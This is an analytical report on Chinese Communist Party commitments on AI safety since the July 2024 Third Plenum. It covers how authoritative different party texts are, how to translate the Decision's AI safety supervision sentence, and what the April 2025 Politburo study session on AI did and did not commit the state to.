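# What China's Leaders Have Committed to on AI Safety Since the July 2024 Third Plenum

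## How China's leadership issues policy signals, and its line on AI before July 2024

Chinese Communist Party bodies set the direction of China's policy on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI), and the government and the legislature turn it into plans, laws and rules that reach companies. Scholars call this arrangement the party-state. In July 2024 the party's Central Committee, a body of a few hundred senior officials, called for a system to supervise AI safety. China's leaders have since returned to the subject many times in a five-year plan, Politburo meetings, speeches at home and abroad, and agreements with the United States. A few of these texts oblige officials across the country to act, while others commit nobody to anything, and the two kinds can look much the same in English translation.

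### Who speaks, and with what authority

The Central Committee meets in full about once a year, in sessions known as plenums. Between plenums, the Politburo runs the party. Xi Jinping, the party's general secretary and China's president, chairs the Politburo, which began its current term in October 2022 with 24 members. Premier Li Qiang heads the State Council, China's cabinet. Ministries and regulators write most of the detailed rules, while the legislature, the National People's Congress (NPC), and its Standing Committee pass laws.

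A policy text's authority depends first on the rank of whoever issued it, a rule that The China Project's *Who speaks for the Chinese government?* (2017) credits to Alice Miller, a former CIA analyst of Chinese elite politics. It also depends on whether the leaders approved the text together. Howard Wang's guide for the research organisation RAND, *Political Discourse, Debate, and Decisionmaking in the Chinese Communist Party* (2025), ranks congress reports, five-year plans and plenum documents highest because leaders argue over the wording in private and approve it together before publication. The report to the Party Congress, which meets every five years, outranks everything in the table below, but the last congress was in 2022.

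| Text, in descending order | Does it order anything? | Whom it binds | Usual route to law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plenum Decision | Yes, often with a deadline | The whole party, and state bodies through their party members | The NPC passes or amends laws; ministries write rules |
| Five-year plan | Yes, as goals and tasks | Governments at every level | Ministries and provinces write matching plans and rules |
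| Politburo meeting | Sometimes; more often it sets a direction | Party bodies, and state bodies through them | Ministries and local governments issue measures |
| Collective study session | No | Nobody formally, though officials take Xi's remarks as guidance | Only through later documents |
| Speech by Xi or the premier | Rarely by itself | Officials must study Xi's speeches; ministries answer to the premier | Through a later party document, plan or State Council rule |
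| Article by a minister | No | Nobody | None; a ministry's rules are separate texts |

A plenum Decision is an order to the party, not a law, so no regulator could fine a company under it. It works because party members run the state. Each ministry has a party group, a small committee that leads it from inside. The CCP Central Committee's regulation on these groups, *中共中央印发《中国共产党党组工作条例》* (2019), requires them to carry out the Central Committee's major decisions. Another regulation, which Chongqing Daily (2022) printed, makes checking that they do so one of the main tasks of the party's discipline commissions.

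The party group of the legislature, the National People's Congress (NPC), also met to study the July 2024 Decision the day after the plenum closed, two days before the public could read the text, according to *The NPC and the 2024 Third Plenum Decision* by NPC Observer, a site that follows Chinese lawmaking. The Central Committee set 2029 as the deadline for carrying out the whole Decision and named seven laws for the NPC to write or revise, none of them about AI. For everything else, Shen Chunyao, who directs the Standing Committee's legislative office, gave three options: pass a law where reform plainly needs one, authorise trials where nobody has enough experience yet, or amend several laws in one package. NPC Observer expected the legislature to supply general wording at best for most measures and leave the details to other state bodies. The Decision's effects on AI may therefore appear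 in regulators' rules as well as in statutes.

Five-year plans go through the party and then the state. For the plan covering 2021 to 2025, a plenum met in October 2020, the Central Committee published its proposals in early November, and the state's full outline followed in March 2021, at the NPC's annual session. Comparing the party's wording in the proposals with the government's tasks in the outline shows what the drafters added or dropped.

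Politburo meetings vary in how binding their results are. The Politburo meets roughly once a month to discuss new proposals and progress on old ones, according to Takshashila Institution's *High Politics in China* (2026). Some meetings produce binding texts. On 27 May 2022, for example, the Politburo approved the CCP Central Committee's *中国共产党政治协商工作条例* (2022), a regulation on political consultation, which the Central Committee issued on 13 June. But a typical meeting on the economy produces a page or two of priorities, and ministries have to work out for themselves what each sentence requires.

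A collective study session is a lecture followed by a speech, though foreign readers often confuse it with a Politburo meeting. Sessions take place about every six weeks, usually in the afternoon after a full meeting, and Xi speaks on the day's topic, according to the translator's notes in CSET (2025), from a research centre at Georgetown University. An outside expert normally lectures, but People's Daily Online's *二十届中央政治局集体学习*, the official list for the current Politburo, includes a few sessions at which the members only reported to one another. By April 2026 the list had reached the twenty-fifth session, and one, in April 2025, was on AI. The Politburo adopts nothing at these sessions. DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) quotes the scholar Yiyi Lu, who said their uses include sending signals to lower officials and building consensus at the top. The East Asian Institute's *CCP Politburo Collective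 Study Sessions* (2020) concludes that signalling has largely displaced learning under Xi. Few subjects get a session, so the choice of subject is itself informative.

Wang gives the best reason for ranking a speech by Xi below a document that a committee wrote. In 2014 Xi began arguing in speeches that the party should weigh security equally with economic development, which had been its first priority since 2002. The following year's plenum communiqué and the next five-year plan kept development first. A plenum did not adopt Xi's position until 2020, as an "integrated approach to development and security". Chinese newspapers used that phrase 40 times in 2019, 655 times in 2020 and 1,594 times in 2021. So even Xi needed six years to get his position from a speech into a collective text. An observer in 2014 could not have known whether the party would adopt it, and the same is true of any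 recent remark by Xi that no party document has yet taken up.

An article under an official's own name carries even less authority. Wang calls such articles semi-authoritative: they show what an influential person thinks, or wants colleagues to think, and can be very useful for explaining a vague phrase. They count for much less than an unsigned editorial in *People's Daily*, the Central Committee's newspaper, but much more than the *Global Times*, a commercial tabloid that foreign journalists often quote.

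### Readouts, set phrases and the word *anquan*

Outsiders almost never see transcripts of leadership meetings. Instead they get a readout, an official summary usually published by the state news agency Xinhua. The Jamestown Foundation's *The Chinese Politburo Hits the Books*, written when Hu Jintao led the party, said that a report on each study session appeared within 24 hours. It gave the topic, the lecturers and the leader's remarks, but not what the other members said. Little has changed since then. DigiChina's *Forum* notes that a Xinhua report remains the fullest public account of each of the AI sessions in 2018 and 2025.

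Xinhua's readout of a Politburo meeting attributes the content to "the meeting", which makes it the position of the whole Politburo, while its readout of a study session attributes the content to Xi. English versions tend to be shorter and less exact than the Chinese, so a claim that depends on one word needs to be based on the Chinese text.

Much of that text consists of set phrases (*tifa*), approved wordings that officials repeat exactly. Party officials treat a change of wording as a change of policy, and lower officials show loyalty by using the current version. Counting how often a phrase appears is a poor way to judge its importance. Many analysts emphasized that *anquan*, "security", appeared 91 times in the 2022 congress report, up from 54 in 2017. Wang objects that a phrase's importance depends on which documents contain it and whether other officials adopt it. In 2012, the party's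 own *Study Times* had already warned cadres against counting words.

When China's leaders dropped a standard phrase about housing in July 2023, the omission signalled a loosening of policy that followed within about two months. Since 2016 their line on the property market had been that "housing is for living in, not for speculation". The phrase still appeared in April 2023, in Xinhua's *Xi presides over meeting on economic work* (2023), but was missing on 24 July. Analysts whom Wu (2023) interviewed for S&P Global cautioned against reading the omission as a reversal. By late September, though, S&P Global (China) Ratings' *Real Estate Monthly Roundup* (2023) listed lower minimum down payments, looser tests for who counts as a first-time buyer in the largest cities, and lower rates on existing mortgages.

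*Anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security". English-speaking engineers distinguish protection against accidents from protection against attackers, but Chinese engineers have long used one word for both, as *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026) explains. When Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, it announced a shift of emphasis that a literal Chinese translation would not show. Carnegie Endowment (2024) observed that the ambiguity often obscures which extreme risks a Chinese speaker has in mind.

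The word *anquan* also covers political content. In 2024 TC260, the national committee for information security standards, issued requirements for generative AI services. It listed material that incites subversion of state power among the main *anquan* risks, and it also told providers to take care with models able to deceive humans, replicate themselves or modify themselves. Wasil and Durgin (2024) translated both passages in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) rightly warns against assuming that Chinese officials who say "AI safety" share the worries of Western AI researchers. Sometimes they do, but the reader has to look at which harms the speaker names to tell.

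### What leaders had already said about AI risk

Xi first devoted a study session to AI on 31 October 2018, with Gao Wen of Peking University as lecturer. DigiChina's translation of the readout is almost entirely about research, industry and competition for technological leadership, with a passage on risk near the end. In that passage, Xi asked officials to analyse and prevent potential risks, to ensure that AI is "secure, reliable, and controllable", and to establish laws, institutions and ethical principles for its healthy development. He set no deadline and did not assign the work to a particular agency. The leadership was already using its standard phrase about control four years before ChatGPT was released.

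The next signal was one sentence in the readout of a Politburo meeting on the economy on 28 April 2023. According to Heide's *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing*, this was the first time a Politburo readout had promoted general AI. In Xinhua's English version, the leaders attached importance to "artificial general intelligence" while "remaining on high alert against risks". The Chinese is milder, using the same verb, "attach importance to", for both developing the technology and preventing risks (重视防范风险). Its term for the technology (通用人工智能) can equally mean general-purpose AI. The English version is therefore weak evidence that the Politburo was alarmed about superhuman machines.

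The sentence led Beijing's city government to issue two documents on general AI within weeks. They dealt mostly with computing power and data, but Heide found that they also supported independent model evaluation and research on aligning AI with human intent. At the end of May, Xi chaired a meeting on national security. Associated Press' *China warns of artificial intelligence risks, calls for increased national security measures* (2023) reported that the party warned of the risks from advances in AI in a statement afterwards.

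Xi announced the third and most detailed text, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), to foreign leaders at the Belt and Road Forum in Beijing in October 2023. It proposes testing and assessment according to levels of risk, and demands that developers "ensure that AI always remains under human control". It also covers misuse by terrorists and criminal groups, ethical review, and an international institution within the United Nations framework. Its complaints about "exclusive groups" and "unilateral coercive measures" are fairly clearly aimed at American export controls. China's ambassador forwarded the Initiative to the UN Secretary-General in a letter dated 23 October 2023. The Initiative makes suggestions to all countries but gives no instructions to Chinese ministries. The following month, China signed the Bletchley Declaration at the first AI Safety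 Summit, in Britain. The declaration refers to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", as quoted by Wasil and Durgin.

By July 2024, Chinese leaders had already called for controllable AI, new laws, tests graded by risk and lasting human control. A later speech that repeats these points adds nothing to their content, even if it sounds striking in English. But the three main texts lacked rank and a domestic addressee. The Initiative, which covered risk in the most detail, was a diplomatic proposal, the Politburo's remark was one sentence in a long economic readout, and the 2018 instructions came from a study session. Even so, the Initiative was put to domestic use in September 2024, when TC260 published its *AI Safety Governance Framework* and gave implementing the Initiative as a purpose of the document.

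## The Third Plenum decision's sentence on AI safety

On 18 July 2024 the Third Plenum issued the high-ranking domestic order that earlier texts on AI risk had lacked: 建立人工智能安全监管制度, officially translated as "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". The words come near the end of the Decision, whose English title is *Further Deepening Reform Comprehensively to Advance Chinese Modernization* (Central Committee of the Communist Party of China, 2024). They fill half a sentence in a document of 60 numbered items. The Decision does not explain them, so outsiders had to infer their meaning from the wording and the surrounding subjects.

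According to Hutong Research's *Resolution Articulates Continuity with Incremental Reforms*, sent to clients the day after the decision was published, Xi chaired the drafting group, which began work in November 2023. Three other members of the Politburo Standing Committee, the party's innermost leadership, were vice chairs. Premier Li Qiang was not in the group, although ministries under him would have to carry out many of the reforms.

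### Translating the twelve characters

Individually, the Chinese words mean "establish", "artificial intelligence", "safety" or "security", "supervision" or "regulation", and "system". The translators added "to ensure", which has no counterpart in the original, and the plural, which Chinese nouns don't have. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, translates the sentence more literally as "Establish an AI safety supervision and regulation system."

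The Chinese word translated as "oversight", *jianguan* (监管), does not imply anything gentler than regulation, though the English word may. Elsewhere in the Decision, the same translators rendered it as "regulation" for markets, "supervision" for cultural heritage, "monitoring" for biological hazards and "oversight" for factory pollution. They seem to have chosen whatever sounded natural in each sentence.

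The last word, *zhidu* (制度), means a standing set of rules and procedures, not an agency. At least one analyst read it as an agency. Singer (2024) wrote in *How the UK Should Engage China at AI's Frontier* that the plenum had underscored the need for "a regulatory body focused on AI safety". The Decision uses a different word for an agency, *jigou* (机构), in item 39, on cultural heritage, where the Central Committee ordered both coordination agencies (机构) and an inspection system (制度) in the same sentence. For AI it ordered only a system, which might include a new agency, but the Decision does not require one.

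The meaning of *anquan* is harder to determine. The word occurs seven times, including once in the heading, in item 51, the paragraph with the AI phrase. The official English translation uses "security" in "public security" and "cybersecurity", "safety" in "overall safety", "workplace safety", "food and drug safety" and the "safety" of AI, and both words in "biosafety and biosecurity".

The translators' choice of "safety" for AI attracted attention because official translations of some earlier documents used "security" instead, according to *AI Safety in China* (2025) by Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that works on AI safety. The choice has some authority because a party body, the Institute of Party History and Literature, translated the Central Committee's text. But Chinese officials carry out the Chinese version, in which *anquan* (安全) can mean either "safety" or "security".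 The compound "*anquan* supervision" (安全监管) is also ordinary administrative language, and item 44 uses it for keeping social security funds safe. Its use for AI is therefore not evidence that the drafters borrowed a concept from AI safety researchers.

The document's name varies in English. The official translators call it a "Resolution", while NPC Observer uses "Decision" because the party usually reserves "resolution" for another type of text (决议).

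### Where the Decision mentions AI

Bit Wise, in *Tech Policy at the Third Plenum*, found four mentions of AI in the Decision, each in a different context.

| Subject of the passage | What the Central Committee called for | Other subjects in the passage |
|---|---|---|
| Growth industries | Better policy and governance systems for promoting AI as a strategic industry | Aviation, new energy, biomedicine, quantum technology |
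| International cooperation | Platforms for working with other countries on AI | Green development, energy, taxation, disaster mitigation |
| Culture and the internet (item 40) | Better mechanisms for developing and managing generative AI | Online content, news, public opinion, protection of minors |
| National security (item 51) | An AI safety supervision system | Disasters, workplace accidents, food and drugs, biosafety, cybersecurity |

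Only the last two deal mainly with controlling AI, and they appear far apart in the Decision. Item 40 is in the part on culture. It starts with internet management, including merging the production and policing of online content and managing news and online public opinion together. The line on generative AI, the technology behind chatbots and image generators, comes next.

Item 51 is in the part on national security, under a heading about public security. It covers major emergencies and disaster relief, workplace accidents, food and drugs, biological hazards, cybersecurity and, last, AI.

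The verbs differ too. The Central Committee wrote "improve" (完善) for generative AI, which made sense because the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main internet regulator, already had rules in force for it. Item 51 also uses verbs that imply something already exists, such as "improve" or "strengthen", for almost everything it covers, but it uses "establish" (建立) only for AI. The leadership evidently thought its generative AI regime needed work and that it did not yet have an AI safety regime.

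#### The risk meant

Sheehan, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, concluded from the phrase's placement that the party was worried about large-scale threats to public safety, comparable to natural disasters, industrial accidents or epidemics. The neighbouring subjects are dangers that can injure large numbers of people. Sheehan was also confident that the phrase does not refer to what chatbots say about politics, because the drafters had dealt with generated content in a separate section.

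The negative half of this argument is good, though slightly overstated. The phrase on AI is in the same sentence as cybersecurity, and Chinese cybersecurity officials do deal with content. TC260's requirements for generative AI, for instance, had listed subversive material among the main *anquan* risks. A cybersecurity official could easily have read "AI safety" to include forbidden content, whatever the drafters meant.

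Item 51 lists AI safety alongside food, drug and workplace safety, biosafety and cybersecurity. This placement is good evidence that the party had physical harm to the public in mind, but it doesn't show whether that harm would come from today's products or from much more powerful systems. Some readers concluded more from it than it supports. Food, drug and workplace rules mostly deal with familiar failures, such as a contaminated batch or a collapsed mine. By analogy, an AI safety regime might deal with a driverless bus that crashes or a faulty program in a power station. Biosafety and cybersecurity are closer to frontier AI risk, since people could use a highly capable model to make a pathogen or attack a network. But nothing in item 51 refers to advanced models, or to people losing control of them.

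#### The ministries in charge

Item 40 clearly falls to the CAC and the party's propaganda officials, but no body is as clearly responsible for item 51. The Ministry of Emergency Management handles disasters and workplace accidents, the market regulator handles food, and the CAC leads on cybersecurity. The Ministry of Science and Technology also had a claim, because its expert committee on AI governance had published ethical norms in 2021 that included keeping AI under human control. Sheehan reported in August 2024 that several parts of the state were competing to lead on AI governance.

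The decision does not name a department to run the AI safety supervision system. In item 60, the CCP Central Committee told departments and regions to "designate competent departments for implementing each reform initiative" and to define their responsibilities. So the Central Committee expected some department to be responsible for the system.

Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17* summarised an interview that the CAC's director, Zhuang Rongwen, gave Xinhua on 12 August about what the Decision meant for the internet. On AI, Zhuang spoke first about developing Chinese models and computing power and guiding their use in industry, then promised standards for safety testing and emergency response, along with measures against misuse. Emergency response would fit well in item 51, but the examples of misuse were leaked personal data, false information and breaches of intellectual property, which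 are much closer to the CAC's existing work on online services. The interview suggests how the regime would look if the CAC built it, but does not prove that the leadership had given the CAC the job, because Zhuang was discussing internet governance.

### What the sentence settles and what it leaves open

The Central Committee committed the party to building an AI safety supervision system by 2029. The same deadline applies to more than 300 other reforms, according to Chen (2024), in *China's Third Plenum 2024*. There is no earlier milestone for AI, though item 60 makes major reforms subject to inspection.

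The AI safety reform was probably meant to be new. According to NPC Observer, Xi told the drafters to leave out general measures and anything already under way, though they did not always comply. The verb "establish" suggests that they followed this instruction on AI safety.

China already had something close to a licensing system for AI, but for other purposes. Under rules that the CAC and other agencies issued in July 2023, developers of public chatbots and image generators have to register with the government. Concordia AI described the process as demanding. A company tests its model against a bank of questions, gives regulators access before launch, and needs approval from both provincial and national officials. By the end of 2024, 302 systems had registered. The tests cover political content, discrimination and other domestic concerns. They do not cover whether a model could help somebody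 make a weapon, although one would expect that from a regime listed next to biosafety.

The Decision leaves nearly all the regime's design choices open. The Central Committee did not define AI safety or say which systems the regime should cover. It set no threshold, such as an amount of computing power or a dangerous ability, that would trigger stricter duties. It also did not say whether companies would need a licence, whether the duties would fall on those who train a model or those who use it, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

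Some vagueness is normal in such a document. Bit Wise called the Decision "an abstract document" that sets priorities, not specific targets or policies. But the drafters could be precise. In item 48, the Central Committee ordered officials to implement an "oversight system for stationary pollution sources centered on emissions permits". The Chinese term for "oversight system" (监管制度) is the same one used for AI.

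The pollution line covers fixed sources, such as factories and power stations, and specifies permits as the main tool for regulating them. It uses the verb "implement" (落实) because the permit scheme already exists. An inspector in 2029 could visit a chemical plant, ask for its permit and compare its emissions with the limits. An equally specific line on AI might have ordered a supervision system for large general-purpose models, centred on a safety licence before release. The Central Committee included no such detail, so an inspector would have no standard in the Decision for judging the finished AI regime.

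The Decision also omits an AI law from its list of seven laws to write or amend, even though the State Council's annual legislative plan had described one as "under preparation" only two months earlier, according to Concordia AI. The omission does not rule out an AI law, since the Decision names no law for most of its reforms.

Officials could meet the 2029 deadline in very different ways. They could set up a licensing authority with power to stop the release of a dangerous model. They could also publish voluntary testing standards, add a paragraph to an existing law and declare the system established. In early 2025 Concordia AI was sure that the government would carry out the provision in some form, given the authority behind it, but called the specific steps unclear. A plenum Decision makes complete inaction unlikely, but it is a much weaker guide to how strict the result will be.

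### The first readings, July to September 2024

AI safety was largely a minor part of the plenum. *China Charts Course for Future Growth with Major Reforms at Key Meeting* (2024), a cover story in the Chinese business magazine Caixin, listed the main takeaways as the rule of law, local government finance, financial legislation and a new model for real estate. Mostly specialists wrote about the AI passages, and they disagreed about which passage mattered.

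Hutong Research was among the first to comment, telling clients on 22 July that Beijing "continues to view AI governance from a content-centric lens". It cited the Decision's line on generative AI and the surrounding material on propaganda and public opinion. It also argued that China had spent years building a sophisticated system for regulating online content before generative AI arrived, and that regulators extended this system to the new technology because it had worked. The 2023 rules on generative AI borrowed from earlier ones on recommendation algorithms and synthetic media. Hutong Research added that Chinese officials could readily understand the danger of political trouble from unpredictable chatbots, given the party's long practice in controlling public discourse.

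Interconnected (2024), a technology newsletter, similarly concluded from the same line that the government saw generative AI more as a risk to manage than as a source of growth. It noted that the term "generative artificial intelligence" appears only once in the decision's roughly 22,000 characters, in the part on culture. A chatbot's answers are partly random, so testing cannot guarantee what it will say, which is uncomfortable for a government that wants full control of public discussion. The newsletter predicted a "wait and see" policy, with more support if the models proved useful in manufacturing or robotics, and did not expect a crackdown like the one on private tutoring companies in 2021.

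Both publications were right about item 40 but did not discuss item 51. That omission undermines Hutong Research's claim about AI governance as a whole. Interconnected's count is weak evidence in any case, because the AI safety supervision system also gets a single mention, and equal counts don't show that the two subjects mattered equally.

Still, the content reading fitted what regulators were doing at the time. Even Sheehan, the best-known advocate of the other view, supplied evidence for it. He told Colville (2024), in *How China Thinks About AI Safety*, that he had expected the CAC to be easing off. But conversations with entrepreneurs at the World AI Conference in Shanghai that July suggested that the CAC was still testing models constantly, and changing its view of unacceptable content from one day or week to the next.

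In a thread that Bit Wise quoted, Sheehan at first called the safety sentence "the clearest indication we've seen" that concern about AI safety had reached the top of the party and that leaders meant to act. By late August, Sheehan was more cautious, describing the sentence as "potentially" significant and saying it had "raised as many questions as it answered".

Sheehan's case rests on a change in how the party used the word *anquan*. When leaders asked for "safe, reliable and controllable" AI in earlier years, Sheehan inferred from the context that they meant national security and Chinese control of the technology. Before 2023, the leadership had treated AI rules largely as a matter of public opinion, which it could leave to the CAC. In the interview with Colville, Sheehan described the Decision as the first document of such high rank to refer directly to AI safety in the sense of public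 safety. Sheehan said the form the supervision system would take was "up for debate".

Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative had already dealt with AI risk in 2023, so the claim that the sentence was first holds only in a narrower sense. The sentence was an advance in the rank of the document it appeared in and in whom it bound, but it described the danger without any of the initiative's detail.

In September China Media Project wrote that AI safety had "moved rapidly up the Party's agenda", and traced the idea of a supervision system to the same initiative. The article appeared just after TC260 published its safety framework, and treated the framework as a first sign of what the supervision system might contain. It also presented the system as part of the plan to improve the management of generative AI, but the drafters had put the two in different parts of the Decision and used different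 verbs for them. That separation is the main evidence that the party meant something beyond content control, and the article's account obscures it.

The two readings conflict less than they first appear to. Item 40 supports the content reading, which describes the rules companies had to obey in the summer of 2024, while item 51 supports the safety reading, which describes something the party had told officials to build. In August Sheehan suggested watching whether the government would set up or strengthen institutions for testing the most advanced models, as Britain and the United States had done in 2023. Rumours of a Chinese AI safety institute had circulated all year, but the government had not announced one.

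## Politburo sessions on AI, October 2024 to July 2026

On 28 October 2024, three months after the Third Plenum, the Politburo held a study session on making China a leading cultural power. Wang Bo, a vice president of Peking University, lectured the members. Xi then spoke about using the internet and information technology to modernise cultural production. He added that, as new technologies such as generative AI emerge, China must balance development and *anquan* (要统筹好发展和安全).

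The wording comes from the "integrated approach to development and security" that a plenum adopted in 2020. Xi described no particular danger and called for no measures. He also treated generative AI as a cultural matter, as the Decision had in item 40. In July 2026 a website run by the CCP Central Committee's propaganda department reprinted the remark in a collection of Xi's statements on AI. The editors placed it under a heading about exchange between civilisations rather than the one for risk and control. The remark is poor evidence that the leadership's thinking on AI safety had changed. Six months after making it, Xi gave the Politburo a much fuller statement.

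### The session of 25 April 2025

On 25 April 2025 the Politburo held a study session on "strengthening the development and supervision of artificial intelligence" (translated in CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo*, 2025), its first on AI since 2018. Trivium China's *Politburo holds a second AI study session after seven years* (2025) reported that no other science and technology subject had ever had a second session, and credited the success of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek with pushing AI to the top of the technology agenda.

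"Supervision" in the topic is *jianguan* (监管), the word the Central Committee had used nine months earlier for the AI safety supervision system. Although supervision was half the official topic, Xinhua left it out of the headline, which was about self-reliance, a focus on applications, and "healthy and orderly" development.

CSIS's *At the 20th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* prints the Chinese text beside an English translation. The Chinese text is roughly 1,020 characters long, including punctuation, and the paragraph on risk accounts for about 110 of them, or 11%.

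| Paragraph, in order | Main content | Share of the text |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | The topic and Xi's overall line | 13% |
| Lecture | Zheng Nanning's talk and the members' discussion | 5% |
| Assessment | AI's importance, China's progress and its weaknesses | 20% |
| Research | Basic theory, advanced chips, basic software | 12% |
| Industry | Applications, computing power, data | 13% |
| Policy and talent | Tax, state purchasing, finance, education | 14% |
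| Risk | Laws, ethics, monitoring, warning, emergency response | 11% |
| International cooperation | Help for poorer countries, common rules | 12% |

Zheng Nanning, an AI researcher at Xi'an Jiaotong University, gave the lecture. Xinhua reported that Zheng "put forward work recommendations" and that the members discussed them, but not what they were or whether anyone agreed with them. The rest of the readout gives Xi's views.

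Xi began by saying that AI was a strategic technology that was changing how people live and work, and that China's overall strength in it had leapt forward. But he admitted "shortcomings and weaknesses" in basic theory and core technologies, in a sentence that CSET's version omits. His remedy was to advance research, industry and applications together, and to improve the institutions and mechanisms for supervising AI (完善人工智能监管体制机制).

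The next paragraph was about self-reliance. Xi wanted officials to concentrate resources on advanced chips and basic software, two areas in which China depended heavily on foreign technology, and to build an "autonomous and controllable" (自主可控) hardware and software system. "Controllable" here means that no foreign supplier or government can cut China off. Xi used the same Chinese word, *kekong* (可控), in the paragraph on risk, where it refers to control of AI itself. An English summary that lists "controllable AI" among Xi's demands can easily conflate the two meanings.

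Xi listed China's advantages in applying AI as plentiful data, a complete range of industries, many places to use the technology and a huge market. Companies were to lead the work, alongside universities and research institutes, and the state would coordinate the building of computing infrastructure. He said government support could include intellectual property protection, tax policy, state purchasing and access to public facilities. AI education was to reach every stage of schooling and the general public, and researchers were to get better career support and fairer evaluation.

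Xi addressed risk only after all this. In the last paragraph, on international cooperation, he said that AI "can be an international public good", that China should help countries in the Global South build technical capacity, and that governments should soon agree on a widely accepted framework of rules and standards.

The 11% is a narrow count. The share rises to 13% if we measure only Xi's speech, without Xinhua's introduction, and to about a sixth of the whole text if we add the clause on supervision and the sentence on global rules. By any of these measures, the session was mainly about catching up with and overtaking other countries in AI. But length is a crude guide to a leadership text, as the half-sentence on AI safety in the Decision showed. Whether the 110 characters contain anything new to officials matters more.

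### The paragraph on risk

Xi said that AI brings unprecedented opportunities for development and unprecedented risks and challenges. Both English translations use "unprecedented" twice, but Xi used two slightly different words. He called the opportunities 前所未有, meaning that they have never existed before, and the risks and challenges 前所未遇, meaning that nobody has encountered them before.

In the paragraph, Xi did not mention weapons, cyberattacks, false information, lost jobs or machines that escape human control. The 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative was far more explicit, referring to terrorists and to keeping AI under human control. Xi's wording was general enough that officials worried about chatbots and officials worried about engineered viruses could both have taken it as support.

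Xi then asked officials to "grasp" AI's trends and regularities (规律, which both translations give as "laws", in the scientific sense) and to speed up work on four kinds of rules:

- laws and regulations (法律法规)
- policies and institutional arrangements (政策制度)
- norms for applying AI (应用规范)
- ethical guidelines (伦理准则)

These differ a good deal in force, since a law can carry penalties and ethical guidelines usually cannot. Application norms would presumably cover how a hospital, school or bank may use AI, and ministries often write such norms as recommendations. Xi did not say which kind should deal with which risk. The verb (制定完善) covers both writing new rules and improving old ones, so the State Council could have complied without drafting a general AI law. Xi said to "speed up" (加紧) this work but set no date.

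The most concrete part of the paragraph is the instruction to build a system for "technology monitoring, risk warning, and emergency response", as CSIS translates it. These form a sequence of watching for signs of trouble, warning those who need to know, and containing the damage with a plan prepared in advance. Chinese officials organise their work on floods and epidemics in much the same way, and item 51 of the Central Committee's Decision had listed AI safety alongside disaster relief and biological hazards. Both facts give some support to Sheehan's view that the leadership had large threats to the public in mind.

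This support is not conclusive, because internet regulators also monitor, warn and respond to emergencies. In an interview about the internet, the CAC's director, Zhuang Rongwen, had also promised emergency-response standards for AI. The term for monitoring (技术监测) is also ambiguous. It can mean watching how the technology develops, which would include tests for dangerous new abilities. It can equally mean using technical tools to watch something else, such as what people post online.

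The sequence also has a gap at the start, because monitoring, warning and response all deal with a danger that has begun to appear. Xi did not mention testing a model before its release, licensing its developer, or stopping a release that looked unsafe. That may not matter much for a faulty product, which a regulator can recall, but an emergency response after release might come too late for a model that anyone can download and that could help make a pathogen. The laws that Xi asked for in the same sentence could supply those earlier controls, but it is unclear from the readout whether he wanted them to.

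The paragraph ends with the leadership's standard phrase: all this is to ensure that AI is safe, reliable and controllable (安全、可靠、可控).

### What had changed since 2018

That closing phrase is identical in Chinese to the one Xi used at the 2018 session. DigiChina translated the 2018 version as "secure, reliable, and controllable", while CSIS and CSET both chose "safety" in 2025. The difference in English is therefore not evidence that Xi moved from security to safety.

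The words around the phrase did change, and they are better evidence. In 2018 Xi linked the phrase to protecting the people's interests and national security. In 2025 he did not mention national security in the paragraph on risk, and he put the phrase directly after the monitoring and emergency system. Sheehan took much of the phrase's earlier meaning to be Chinese control of the technology. In 2025 that subject had its own paragraph, on chips and software, and the paragraph on risk was about the dangers of AI from any country.

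The topic changed as well. In 2018 it was the current state of AI and its trends, with no mention of supervision. Xi asked officials at that session to analyse and prevent "potential" risks. Seven years later he called the risks "unprecedented" and mentioned them in the same sentence as the opportunities.

Xi's 2025 request for laws and ethical principles largely repeated the 2018 readout, though it added application norms and a sense of urgency. The more important addition was a monitoring, warning and emergency response system. The 2018 instruction to prevent risks was so general that any research project or ethics committee might have satisfied it. The new system would need people assigned to monitor risks, a channel for warnings and someone with authority to act on them.

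Xi's 2025 remarks are less of an advance when compared with other texts. Zhuang had already spoken of emergency response, and the 2023 Initiative had included risk-graded testing, which Xi left out. But Xi was now addressing the people who run China's provinces, ministries and propaganda system, not foreign governments.

However, the readout does not contain the Central Committee's phrase from the previous July, "AI safety supervision system" (人工智能安全监管制度). Xi spoke of supervision without the word *anquan* in front of it, and used "improve" where the Central Committee had written "establish". The monitoring and emergency system was plausibly meant as part of what the Decision had ordered, since Xi's remarks share vocabulary with the Decision and he led its drafting. But because the phrase is missing, he may instead have been talking about AI rules in general.

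### What the session could and could not commit the state to

On 25 April 2025, the Politburo held a study session on AI and a separate meeting on the economy, and only the economy meeting was a decision-making one. People's Daily, the newspaper of the CCP Central Committee, lists Politburo meetings and study sessions separately. The formal business on its list of meetings includes discussing the draft of the 15th Five-Year Plan in February 2026, before it went to the legislature, and reviewing a regulation on local party committees that March. The AI study session produced no such document.

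Xi told the April session to speed up AI legislation, but this gave the National People's Congress no new duty. The session did not assign any ministry to build the monitoring system. It provided no budget and, unlike the Decision, no deadline or inspection. If China had no AI emergency plan in 2030, no official would have broken an order given at the session.

The session also showed every senior official that Xi considered AI important enough to occupy the whole Politburo for an afternoon, and that supervision was officially part of the subject. A ministry that wanted to write rules on AI emergencies could now quote Xi in support, which helps in arguments with other ministries over money and jurisdiction. Local leaders could also quote him in support of chips, data centres and subsidies, and they had much more text to quote. Trivium China expected a wave of government support for AI, some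 of it wasteful, and summarised Xi's points on risk in one item of a list of five, "Formulating AI regulations and standards".

Study sessions can also supply wording for later documents, and Xi has reused part of the paragraph on risk. In a speech in Shanghai in July 2026, he repeated its sequence of technology monitoring, risk warning and emergency response, and the propaganda department's website printed the two passages one after the other. Fifteen months after the session, the sequence had become part of Xi's regular vocabulary on AI. Regular use by Xi still falls short of collective approval, which his argument about security and development took six years to receive.

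### Other study sessions up to 2026

The Politburo does not appear to have held another session on AI, although the list in the CCP Central Committee's newspaper leaves out the thirteenth session of the current term.

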